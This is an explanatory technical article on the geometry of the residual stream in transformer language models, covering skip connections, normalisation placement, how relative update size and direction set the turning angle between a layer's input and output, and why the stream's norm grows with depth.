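# Residual stream geometry in transformers: how layer outputs relate to their inputs

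## The transformer layer and its skip connection

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing that vector. The stream's geometry describes how long the vector is at each depth and how far each layer turns it. In many models the turn is small, so a layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input. Whether a small turn implies that the layer is nearly linear, or that the model could do without that layer, depends on arithmetic that begins inside a single layer.

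### Tokens, attention and the MLP

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a list of numbers, a vector called the embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and used 512 numbers per token; large models now use thousands. The network carries one vector per token through its layers. We call a token's vector at a given depth its state, written h. After the last layer, a matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

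Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, then compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens. Closer matches get larger weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In a model that predicts the next token, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that widens it, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design, then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the width back to 512. The original nonlinear function set negative numbers to zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

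### Lengths and angles

Take a state with only two coordinates, h = (3, 4). Its norm, or length, is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Dividing it by both norms gives the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

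Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for vectors in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though the second is twice as long.

Now suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to the state (3, 4), so that its output is (4, 4). The vector a layer or sublayer adds is called its update, written f. The dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 4) is 28, and their norms are 5 and about 5.66, so their cosine similarity is about 0.99. The turning angle, meaning the angle between the layer's input state and its output state, is about 8 degrees. Although the cosine similarity is close to 1, the relative update size r, meaning the norm of the update divided by the norm of the state, is 1/5.

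### The layer in equations

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the layer that most current language models use. In slightly simplified notation:

$$a = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$$
$$h' = h + a$$
$$m = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$
$$h_{\text{out}} = h' + m$$

Norm, with a capital letter, is an operation that brings a vector to a standard size, whereas the norm of a vector is a number. The two additions are the skip connections, where the unchanged state is added to the sublayer's output. The update of the whole layer is the attention output a plus the MLP output m, which equals the layer's output minus its input. The MLP output depends on a because the MLP receives a state that already contains a. The update also depends on other tokens, since attention draws on their states.

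The next layer takes h_out as its input and adds its own two updates. Repeating the substitution from the embedding h₀ to the top of a network with L layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all updates. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 96-layer model from 2020, that makes one embedding and 192 updates for each token. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this sum to the output scores. The final normalisation multiplies every term by the same factors, so each term adds separately to the scores. The network is more complex than the sum suggests, because every update is a nonlinear function of what came before it and the shared factors depend on the whole sum.

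### From image networks to the residual stream

Skip connections come from image recognition. In 2015 researchers were puzzled that adding layers past a certain depth made networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. (A layer here is a single set of weights, whereas a transformer layer contains several.) The shallower network misclassified 27.94% of the test images and the deeper one 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting could not explain the difference. In principle it could have copied the 18-layer network and let its remaining layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

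To remedy this, He and colleagues changed what the layers have to learn. If the ideal mapping is H(x), the layers learn the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and the network adds x back afterwards. Passing the input through unchanged then requires only weights near zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for an 18-layer network of the same kind. On a smaller image set, they also measured how strongly the layers responded. Layers in deeper networks had smaller responses, so each layer changed the signal less. This result is a precedent for the small turns that people now measure in language models.

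These first residual networks still applied a nonlinear function after each addition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, argued for leaving the skip path unmodified. If every unit multiplies the skip path by some number λ, an early signal reaches the end multiplied by λ once for each unit it passes. Their 110-layer network had 54 units, so with λ = 0.9 only about 0.3% of the signal would remain. The gradient, the derivative that training uses to adjust the early weights, shrinks by the same factor. Their experiments on the small image set supported this argument. The plain skip path gave an error of 6.61%, while halving the path either made training fail or, when they also halved the other branch, gave 12.35%. Replacing the path with learned matrices gave 12.22%. Those matrices could have represented the plain path exactly, so the higher error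 came from difficulty in training and not from a limit on what the network could express. The improved design removed the nonlinear function that followed each addition from the path. Inside the branch, it put normalisation and the nonlinear function before each set of weights instead of after it.

Transformers had skip connections from the start, but the current view of them is more recent. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the sum as a "communication channel", because the stream does no processing itself and the sublayers exchange information only through it. A sublayer reads by applying a matrix to the state and writes by adding the product of another matrix. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head, one of several that run in parallel, often works with 64 or 128. Two heads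 can therefore write to separate parts of the space without interfering, and what a head writes stays there until a later sublayer cancels it.

Elhage and colleagues trace the residual stream to highway networks and LSTMs, earlier designs that put adjustable gates on a similar path. They also credit the logit lens, a method by the blogger nostalgebraist that applies the final scoring matrix to intermediate states. Part of the framing came from Nelson Elhage's discovery of neurons that appeared to do memory management, clearing out of the stream what earlier layers had put in. Such clearing would make sense because the stream is crowded. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLPs below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The framework itself came from toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and its main derivations leave out normalisation, which any account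 of length and angle has to include.

### Where the normalisation sits

The original transformer normalised after each addition, an arrangement now called post-norm. The four equations above describe pre-norm, which normalises only the sublayer's input.

| Design | One sublayer step | What happens to the running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(h + Sublayer(h)) | Rescaling after every addition |
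| Pre-norm | h + Sublayer(Norm(h)) | No rescaling until the final Norm |
| Peri-norm | h + Norm(Sublayer(Norm(h))) | No rescaling until the final Norm |

The field moved to pre-norm because it trains more easily. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that a post-norm network starts training with large gradients near its output, which makes large training steps unstable. The usual remedy is a warm-up, a period of very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, conjecture that post-norm is hard to train because normalising the sum acts like the factor λ on the skip path in the image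 networks.

Post-norm sometimes performs better than pre-norm. On a large English-to-German task, Nguyen and Salazar got 27.58 BLEU with post-norm and 26.83 with pre-norm, and the survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) also gives post-norm a slight edge after careful tuning. Pre-norm nevertheless became standard for large language models because it is easier to train. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which argues for a return to post-norm, still calls pre-norm the default and names GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples.

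Labels for where a model normalises can be misleading, because papers use them differently. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li et al., 2025) lists Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2 as peri-norm, meaning that they normalise a sublayer's output as well as its input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes OLMo 2 as post-norm, but explains in a footnote that the model computes h + Norm(Sublayer(h)) and not the original Norm(h + Sublayer(h)). Under either label, OLMo 2 normalises the update before the addition and does not normalise the sum, which is the property that matters for the geometry. A few hybrid models include some original post-norm layers, and for those models the plain sum no longer holds.

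In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the running sum before the final normalisation. An update of length 1 from the third layer is still present at length 1 after the last layer, unless later updates cancel it. The length of the sum can change between layers, and in practice it grows with depth. In a post-norm model, each normalisation resets the length of the sum, shrinking or stretching everything already in it.

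### What normalisation discards

Two versions of Norm are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. For a vector x it subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it. For a vector with d coordinates their RMSNorm is

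$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with a learned vector g. It did about as well in their experiments and ran faster, and most recent language models use it.

Both versions discard the length of the state. Multiplying x by a positive number α also multiplies RMS(x) by α, so RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x). The same holds for LayerNorm, because the mean and standard deviation both grow by α. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the cancellation very slightly inexact. With g set to 1, RMSNorm maps (3, 4) and (30, 40) to the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13), and its outputs always lie on a sphere of radius √d. The learned factors stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, as Kan and colleagues prove for LayerNorm, but they do not restore the original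 length. LayerNorm also discards the component that all coordinates share, which is one dimension out of thousands.

The update from a pre-norm sublayer depends only on the direction of the state it receives, but how far that update turns the state also depends on the state's length. Suppose an MLP sublayer receives (3, 4) and produces the update (1, 0). The sum is (4, 4), which is 8 degrees away from the input, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the state were (30, 40), the MLP would get the same normalised input and produce the same update, but the sum would be (31, 40), less than one degree away from the input, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. A cosine similarity near 1 between a layer's input and output therefore doesn't by itself show that the layer did little.

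## How the size and direction of an update set the angle between input and output

The update (1, 0) turned the state (3, 4) further than the state (30, 40) because its relative size r was larger for (3, 4). The update's direction also matters. If the layer had added (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the state (3, 4) would have become (3.6, 4.8) without turning. The turning angle is therefore determined by r and the cosine similarity c between the update and the input state.

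### The formula

The squared length of the output expands like any squared sum:

$$\lVert h+f\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot f + \lVert f\rVert^2$$

By definition ‖f‖ equals r‖h‖, and the dot product h·f equals c‖h‖‖f‖, which is rc‖h‖². Substituting both and taking the square root gives the norm ratio, the length of the output divided by the length of the input:

$$\frac{\lVert h+f\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$$

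The dot product of input and output is h·(h + f) = ‖h‖²(1 + rc). Dividing it by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h,\,h+f) = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

For (3, 4) and (1, 0), r is 0.2 and c is 0.6, so the cosine is 1.12 divided by the square root of 1.28, or 0.99 as before. The formula works for an attention sublayer, an MLP sublayer or a whole layer, as long as h is the state just before the update is added.

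When the update is perpendicular to the state, c is 0. The cosine between input and output is then 1/√(1 + r²), and the turning angle is the arctangent of r.

| r (with c = 0) | Cosine of input and output | Turning angle | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 11.3° | 1.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 1.118 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° | 1.414 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 63.4° | 2.236 |

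*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a transformer in which every update is perpendicular by construction, so these values hold exactly. The model sets the relative size of each update, and therefore the turning angle, before computing the update's direction.

For a perpendicular update, the cosine is roughly 1 − r²/2 when r is small, so it falls slowly at first. An update a tenth as long as the state lowers it by only 0.005. The exact relation is r = √(1/cos² − 1), so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an r of about 0.14, and a cosine of 0.95 to about 0.33. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a cosine of 0.99 between consecutive layers of the language model OPT-175B, which is compatible with perpendicular updates about a seventh as long as the state.

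### The largest possible turn

Suppose the length of the update is fixed and its direction can vary. The tip of h + f then lies on a sphere of radius r‖h‖ around the tip of h. If r is below 1, the origin lies outside this sphere, and the output that turns furthest from h lies along a line from the origin that just touches the sphere. Such a line meets the radius at a right angle. The state, the update and the output therefore form a right triangle with the state as its longest side, and the sine of the turning angle is ‖f‖/‖h‖. For r below 1,

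$$\theta \le \arcsin(r)$$

For a given r, the update turns the state furthest when it is perpendicular to the output, not to the input. Setting f·(h + f) to zero gives rc + r² = 0, so c = −r. The update therefore points slightly backwards and shortens the state.

For small updates, the largest possible angle between input and output is only slightly larger than the angle a perpendicular update produces. When the update is 0.2 times as long as the input (r = 0.2), the maximum is 11.5 degrees and a perpendicular update gives 11.3. At r = 0.5, the two angles are 30 and 26.6 degrees. Above r = 1, the sphere of possible outputs encloses the origin, so the output can point in any direction, including opposite to the input.

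A small update thus guarantees a high cosine, but a large update can also leave the cosine high, because an update that points exactly along the state does not turn it, whatever its length. A measured turning angle θ below 90 degrees therefore gives only a lower bound on r, which is sin θ. For example, a cosine of 0.99 means that r is at least 0.14.

### The part along the state and the part across it

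Every update splits into a part parallel to the state and a part perpendicular to it:

$$f = \alpha h + f_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{f\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2} = rc, \qquad \lVert f_\perp\rVert = r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\lVert h\rVert$$

The output is then (1 + α)h + f⊥. On its own, the parallel part only lengthens or shortens the state, as long as α is above −1. (At −1 it would cancel the state, and below that reverse it.) Only the perpendicular part can turn the state. The turning angle follows from the two sides of a right triangle:

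$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert f_\perp\rVert}{(1+\alpha)\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{r\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+rc}$$

For example, the state h = (20, 20, 10) has length 30, and the update f = (4, −2, 5) has length √45, or about 6.71. The relative update size r is 6.71/30, or 0.224. The dot product of h and f is 80 − 40 + 50 = 90, so the cosine c of the angle between them is 90/(30 × 6.71), or 0.447. Then α = rc is 0.1, so the parallel part of the update is a tenth of the state, (2, 2, 1). Subtracting it from f leaves (2, −4, 4), which has length 6. The dot product of this remainder with h is 40 − 80 + 40 = 0, which confirms that it is perpendicular to h.

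The output is (24, 18, 15), with length √1125, or about 33.5. The norm ratio is 1.118, which matches √(1 + 0.2 + 0.05). The dot product of input and output is 990, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 30 × √1125, gives a cosine of 0.984. The turning angle is the arctangent of 6/33, or 10.3 degrees.

If the layer had added only the perpendicular part, the output would have been (22, 16, 14), a turn of 11.3 degrees from the input. The parallel part doesn't turn the state, but it lengthens it, so the same perpendicular part turns it by a smaller angle.

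### What reaches the next sublayer

A pre-norm model normalises the output before passing it to the next sublayer. Adding only the parallel part of the update to the example state (20, 20, 10) gives (22, 22, 11), and RMSNorm maps both to the same vector. What the next sublayer receives from this token therefore changes only if the update changes the state's direction.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean from every coordinate, which *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes as a projection. This removes any rotation caused by adding the same number to every coordinate. For example, adding (6, 6, 6) to (20, 20, 10) rotates it by about 4 degrees, but LayerNorm gives the same output for both vectors. In a model with LayerNorm, the angle that matters to the next sublayer is therefore the one between the states after their means are subtracted.

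The tiny constant in the denominator of Norm matters only for very short states. The formula in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) implies that a constant of 0.00001 makes the normalised vector about 5% too short when the typical coordinate size is 0.01.

The parallel part still affects later updates, because it changes the length of the state, and that length sets r for every update that follows. To measure how much length varies between states with nearly the same direction, Figliolia and Millidge sorted the states at each layer of ordinary pre-norm models, with 18 to 40 layers, into 32,000 groups by direction. Within a group, the 10th percentile of length was 72 to 81% of the group's average, and the 90th percentile was 121 to 130%. If a sublayer added the same perpendicular update to every state in a group, with r = 0.2 at the average length, it would turn a state at 72% of that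 length by about 15 degrees and one at 130% by about 9. The sublayer cannot correct for this difference because normalisation has removed the length from its input.

In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) deleted the parallel and perpendicular parts of the updates, one at a time, from trained models. In the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the parallel part of the MLP updates raised the prediction loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) by 0.12. Deleting the perpendicular part raised it by 16, which made the model unusable.

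Comparing the two deletions is unfair because the parts differ in size. In the same model's attention updates, the perpendicular part alone had 95% of the full update's length on average, so deleting it removes nearly all of the update. In a fairer test with smaller edits, changes to the parallel part still harmed the larger Qwen3-1.7B much less than changes to the perpendicular part. But deleting the parallel part from Qwen3-1.7B's attention updates did lower its average score on seven benchmarks, from 61.6 to 59.2. This is consistent with the geometry, because the deletion changes the length of the state and therefore the effect of later updates.

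A trained model can depend on the parallel part of its updates, but a model trained without that part from the start can do at least as well. In *Revisiting Residual Connections*, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that added only the perpendicular part of each update. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.1% to 75.5%, while results for convolutional networks were mixed. He, Zhang and Yan did the same for attention in a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and its average benchmark score rose from 60.2 to 60.9.

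### What unrelated directions look like

To judge whether a measured c is large, we can compare it with the c of an update whose direction is random and unrelated to the state. Rotating both vectors together does not change their cosine, so we can rotate them until the state lies along the first axis. Then c is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the typical size of c by symmetry. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so c averages 0, and its standard deviation is therefore 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so random directions often lie close together. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, it is 1/64, or 0.016.

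Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the probability density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions is proportional to (sin θ)^(d − 2). In two dimensions the exponent is zero, so all angles are equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs lie between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees, and the density at 80 degrees is about 10²⁷ times lower than at 90.

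A value of c near 0 is therefore the natural baseline, and the right-angle table is the natural first guess for a layer when only r is known. The table may not hold for trained models, because a sublayer computes its update from the state, so the two can easily be related. When He, Zhang and Yan deleted the parallel part of the attention updates in Qwen3-0.6B, the updates changed by 25% of their length on average. That fraction is the absolute value of c, and chance would give only about 0.03 in a thousand dimensions. In Oh and colleagues' small vision transformers with ordinary updates, c fell during training and often became negative.

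For small updates, a moderate c hardly affects the angle but greatly increases the growth in length. With r = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 0.25 reduces the angle only from 5.7 to 5.4 degrees but increases the growth in length from 0.5% to 3%. This difference can compound over many layers.

### Why r and c need separate reporting

The input-output cosine merges r and c into one number, and very different layers can share the same value:

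| r | c | Norm ratio | Cosine of input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | −0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

All three layers turn the state by about 8 degrees. The layer with r = 0.14 adds a small update roughly perpendicular to the state. The layer with r = 1 adds a vector as long as the state and nearly doubles its length, and the layer with c = −0.99 cuts the state's length in half.

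Reporting the norm ratio n alongside cos θ lets readers recover both the update's size relative to the input, r, and the cosine between the update and the input, c: r² = 1 + n² − 2n cos θ, and c = (n cos θ − 1)/r. The formulas hold for each token but not exactly for averages over many tokens, so it is safer to compute r and c for each token before averaging.

Csordás and colleagues plot r and c separately for Llama 3.1 70B. They compare the attention update with the state before attention, and the MLP update with the state after the attention update has been added. They interpret c near zero as a layer writing a new feature, negative c as erasing existing features, and positive c as strengthening them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets c the same way and uses the point where it turns from negative to positive to measure how much of its depth a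 model uses.

This interpretation has limits, some of which Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that features occupy perpendicular directions, but models probably represent more features than they have dimensions. Also, c combines all of the update's effects into one number, so opposite effects can cancel. If each coordinate of (20, 20, 10) were a feature, the update (0, −5, 10) would erase a quarter of the second and double the third. Its dot product with the state is −100 + 100 = 0, so c would be 0 and the update would be misread as adding something new.

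The cosine also depends on whether the update is compared with the state before or after the addition. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* describes comparing it with the "resulting" state. If that means the state after the addition, the cosine becomes (r + c)/√(1 + 2rc + r²). A perpendicular update with r = 0.2 would then score 0.196 instead of 0, because the output contains the update, and the sign would change at c = −r instead of c = 0.

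## Why the stream grows longer with depth

An update lengthens the state whenever 2rc + r² is positive, that is, when c > −r/2. A perpendicular update therefore always lengthens the state, and an update shortens it only if it points far enough backwards. In a pre-norm model these increases accumulate at a rate that depends on whether later updates are longer than earlier ones. Trained and untrained networks differ in this respect.

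### The square-root law in untrained networks

Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1, and each update is perpendicular to the state it joins. Each addition then raises the squared length by exactly 1. Before update number l, the sum contains the embedding and l − 1 updates, so

$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

The first update turns the state by 45 degrees, the 16th by 14 degrees and the 100th by 5.7 degrees. The later updates turn the state less only because it is longer by then.

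In a network with random weights that average zero, a sublayer's last matrix produces an update in a direction unrelated to the state, and therefore nearly perpendicular to it. Updates at different depths also have similar lengths, because normalisation gives every sublayer an input of the same length.

Xiong and colleagues proved a version of this law for untrained pre-norm transformers, under the simplifying assumption that attention averages all tokens equally. In their setting the MLP adds d/2 to the expected squared length, where d is the number of coordinates. The factor of a half appears because the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. Attention adds between 0 and d, depending on how similar the averaged tokens are. At layer l, the expected squared length therefore satisfies

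$$\left(1+\tfrac{l}{2}\right)d \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l\rVert^2 \;\le\; \left(1+\tfrac{3l}{2}\right)d$$

If every layer adds the same amount, r falls roughly as 1/√l for any amount in this range. In an untrained post-norm network, the stream's expected squared length just before rescaling is 3d/2 at every depth.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found the same result in residual image networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate using its mean and spread over a batch of training images. They worked with the variance of the coordinates, which equals the squared length divided by d when the coordinates average zero. At initialisation, the variance on the skip path of block l was close to l and each block's update had a variance of about 1, so the update supplied 1/(l + 1) of the variance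 of the block's output. In a convolutional network, the variance was still proportional to depth, with a constant of proportionality slightly below 1.

Without normalisation, a longer state produces a proportionally longer update. In De and Smith's unnormalised networks, the update had the same variance as the state, so the variance doubled at every block and r stayed at 1.

De and Smith then tested whether the small relative updates made deep networks trainable. They removed normalisation and multiplied each update by a learnable number. When this number started at one over the square root of the number of blocks, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.2% accuracy on a small image set, against 94.6% with batch normalisation. When it started at 1, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. In another version, they divided each block's whole output by √2, which stops the length from growing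 but leaves r at 1. This version reached only 88.9% at 100 layers and failed to train at 1,000. Deep networks therefore needed updates that were small relative to the state, as well as a limit on the growth in length.

### Growth in trained models

Training replaces the square-root law with faster growth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters. At initialisation, the variance of its states rose roughly linearly with depth, so their length grew roughly as the square root of depth. As training went on, the growth in variance with depth became exponential. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, saw the change begin after about 2,000 training steps. Variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers but climbed as high as 175 in the last layer. Starting with smaller MLP weights did not prevent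 this increase.

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly 4.9-fold in total. This rate is an average over dozens of prompts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training text. It excludes the first token, whose norm changes differently across layers.

Many other open models also have long stretches of exponential growth, but not all do. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the growth rate itself rises with depth. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls over part of the depth, so some of their updates must point partly against the stream. *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that the stream grew faster in trained networks than in untrained ones, mostly in the final layers, so averaging the growth rate over depth can obscure a late increase.

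The amount of growth also varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, the norm grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. It also reports a growth rate of 33% per layer for Qwen3-8B-Base, but that rate cannot hold throughout the model. Over 36 layers it would multiply the norm by more than 25,000, and about five layers at that rate would be enough to produce the 4.4-fold total.

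The low figure for Gemma-2-2B fits its design, which normalises each update before adding it to the stream. Kim and colleagues argue that this keeps growth moderate, and the stream grew much less in their own peri-norm models than in their pre-norm ones. If every normalised update has the same variance and is uncorrelated with the state, the state's variance rises by a fixed amount at each step, so its length grows roughly with the square root of depth. The design doesn't guarantee this, because the learned factors in the output normalisation can still make later updates longer.

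### What exponential growth implies about the updates

The length of late layers' updates determines whether those layers lose influence as the stream grows exponentially. The table compares three idealised cases, each starting from an embedding of length 1. In the last row, g is the norm ratio of a single layer.

| Updates | Norm before update l | Relative size of update l |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, perpendicular to the state | √l | 1/√l |
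| Length 1, along the state | l | 1/l |
| Constant r and c | g^(l−1) | Constant |

If updates have a fixed length, the norm grows at most linearly, even if they all point the same way. Exponential growth requires updates that keep getting longer. If r and c stay constant, the norm grows exponentially and every layer turns the state by the same angle. Square-root growth is slower, but later layers still turn the state by smaller angles.

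Trained models lie somewhere between these cases. *Transforming Rank* found that even after training, the updates in its networks were smaller relative to the stream at greater depth.

The growth rate alone does not determine r either. A norm ratio of 1.045 means that 2rc + r² equals 0.092, and many pairs of r and c satisfy this equation:

| r | c | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1 | 0° |
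| 0.10 | 0.41 | 5.0° |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 10.9° |
| 0.30 | 0 | 16.9° |

An update in the same direction as the state needs to be only 4.5% as long as the state to produce this growth, and no shorter update could. A perpendicular update must be about 30% as long. Layers with the same growth rate can therefore turn the state by anywhere from 0 to 17 degrees, or by more if c is negative.

In GPT2-XL, attention and MLP outputs of the measured lengths would make the state grow by far less than 4.5% if the state and both outputs were all perpendicular to one another, and by far more if all three were parallel. The outputs must therefore point partly along the state or partly along each other. The lengths alone are not enough to tell which, because two aligned outputs add up to a longer update even when both are perpendicular to the state.

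If the update's alignment with the state accounts for the growth, even a weak alignment would be enough. With r = 0.20, the required c is 0.13, which means the two vectors are 83 degrees apart. That c is still about five times the chance level, because GPT2-XL's states have 1,600 coordinates and a random update would have a c of about ±0.025.

### Where the longer updates come from

Each layer normalises its input, so a longer state cannot by itself produce a longer update. Later updates might be longer because later layers have larger weights or normalisation factors, or because some property of the state survives normalisation and lengthens the output. For example, later states might combine more features, and an MLP might respond more strongly to such a mixture even when its length is the same.

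Tests on GPT2-XL mostly support larger weights as the cause. In each of a layer's 25 attention heads, the product of two weight matrices determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and the size of these products grows with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. But the absolute sizes match poorly. When every head in a layer receives the same random vector, their combined output is about five times as long as the real attention output. The gap may arise because real heads attend heavily to the first token, whose contribution may be small, or because random vectors are a poor substitute for real states.

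The result for the MLPs is similar but less complete. Random inputs of a fixed size produce outputs that grow at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. Since the inputs are the same at every depth, this growth must come from the layers' parameters, yet no single MLP weight matrix grows at that rate. Part of the explanation is that the share of active hidden neurons rises between about layers 5 and 20. Random inputs also activate about four times as many neurons as real states do, which makes the outputs too long. The tests therefore show that much of the growth comes from the parameters, but they don't fully identify the mechanism in the MLPs.

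These weight sizes include the learned factors of the preceding normalisation, so they do not show whether the factors or the matrices grew. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters and saw the norm rise with depth. They consider the normalisation factors the likelier source of the long outputs, because training penalised large weights.

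### Why training might favour a longer stream

One explanation is that outweighing old content is easier than cancelling it. A later sublayer can outweigh a vector in the stream by writing something longer, but to cancel it, the sublayer has to add its exact negative, matching both length and direction. At 4.5% growth per layer, the state's length doubles in about 16 layers, which halves the share of a vector that stays unchanged.

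Exact cancellation is difficult because normalization removes the stream's length from a pre-norm layer's input. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the layer can match this length only on average across tokens. Suppose an update exactly cancels a feature in a state of average length, and the feature makes up the same share of every state. In a state 25% longer than average, the update would leave 20% of the feature. In a state 20% shorter than average, it would overshoot and leave a reversed copy 25% as large as the original feature. Approximate cancellation is still possible when most states are close to the average length.

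Some evidence fits this explanation. In GPT2-XL, the exceptions to steady growth include the first token, whose state is the same in every text, so a layer could learn the exact length it needs to cancel. But norms fall in some EleutherAI models, which shows that updates can shorten ordinary states too. Elhage and colleagues also found neurons that appear to clear old content from the stream. Outweighing may be common, but it can't be the only way models deal with old content.

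Franke and colleagues estimate how long an update must be to overwrite the stream completely. After L independent updates of length 1, the stream is about √L long, so the next layer needs an update of about that length. A perpendicular update as long as the stream has an r of 1 and lengthens the stream by 41%. GPT2-XL's stream grows by 4.5% per layer, so its typical layer doesn't overwrite the whole stream. The argument still explains why later layers would need longer updates to have the same effect as earlier ones.

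Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls weights towards zero at every step, works against this growth. Figliolia and Millidge argue that it discourages late layers from writing the long updates that a long stream requires, because the input has a fixed length and a longer output needs larger weights. The learned factors of the normalisation are often exempt from weight decay, so they can lengthen updates without penalty. But they scale whole coordinates, so they offer less control over the update than the weight matrices do.

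Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested weight decay directly. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters at five strengths of decay and kept the other settings fixed. Stronger decay consistently lowered the variance after the last layer. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Weight decay | Perplexity |
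|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 |
| 1 | 15.55 |
| 3 | 773.42 |

Moderate decay shortened the stream and improved prediction. At the two highest settings the variance fell below 25, but prediction got worse, and at a decay of 3 the model was useless. A shorter stream is therefore not better in itself. Strong decay damages a model in other ways, so the result does not show that good prediction requires a long stream.

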